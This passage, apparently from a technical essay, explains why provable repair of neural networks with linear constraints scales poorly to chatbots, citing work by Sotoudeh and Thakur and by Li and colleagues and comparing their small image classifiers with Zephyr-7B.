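A reworded question is a new input to a chatbot, so twenty constraints for Paulsen's twenty questions would not cover a twenty-first. Each constraint also covers only the next token, so if the reply begins with "She was born in", the token after that needs its own constraint. Constraining whole regions of inputs hardly helps, since the different ways of asking about a birthplace do not lie on a line between two prompts. In the worst case, the number of linear pieces grows exponentially. Sotoudeh and Thakur compute these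 pieces for lines in large networks, but for flat two-dimensional regions only in medium-sized ones.

The networks in these studies are small by current standards. Sotoudeh and Thakur's leading example is SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 weights, and the largest network Li and colleagues tested was VGG16, another image classifier. The linear program for a repair has one unknown for every weight in the chosen layer, so repairing a single query matrix in Zephyr-7B, one of the models used to test CLUE, would involve nearly 17 million unknowns.
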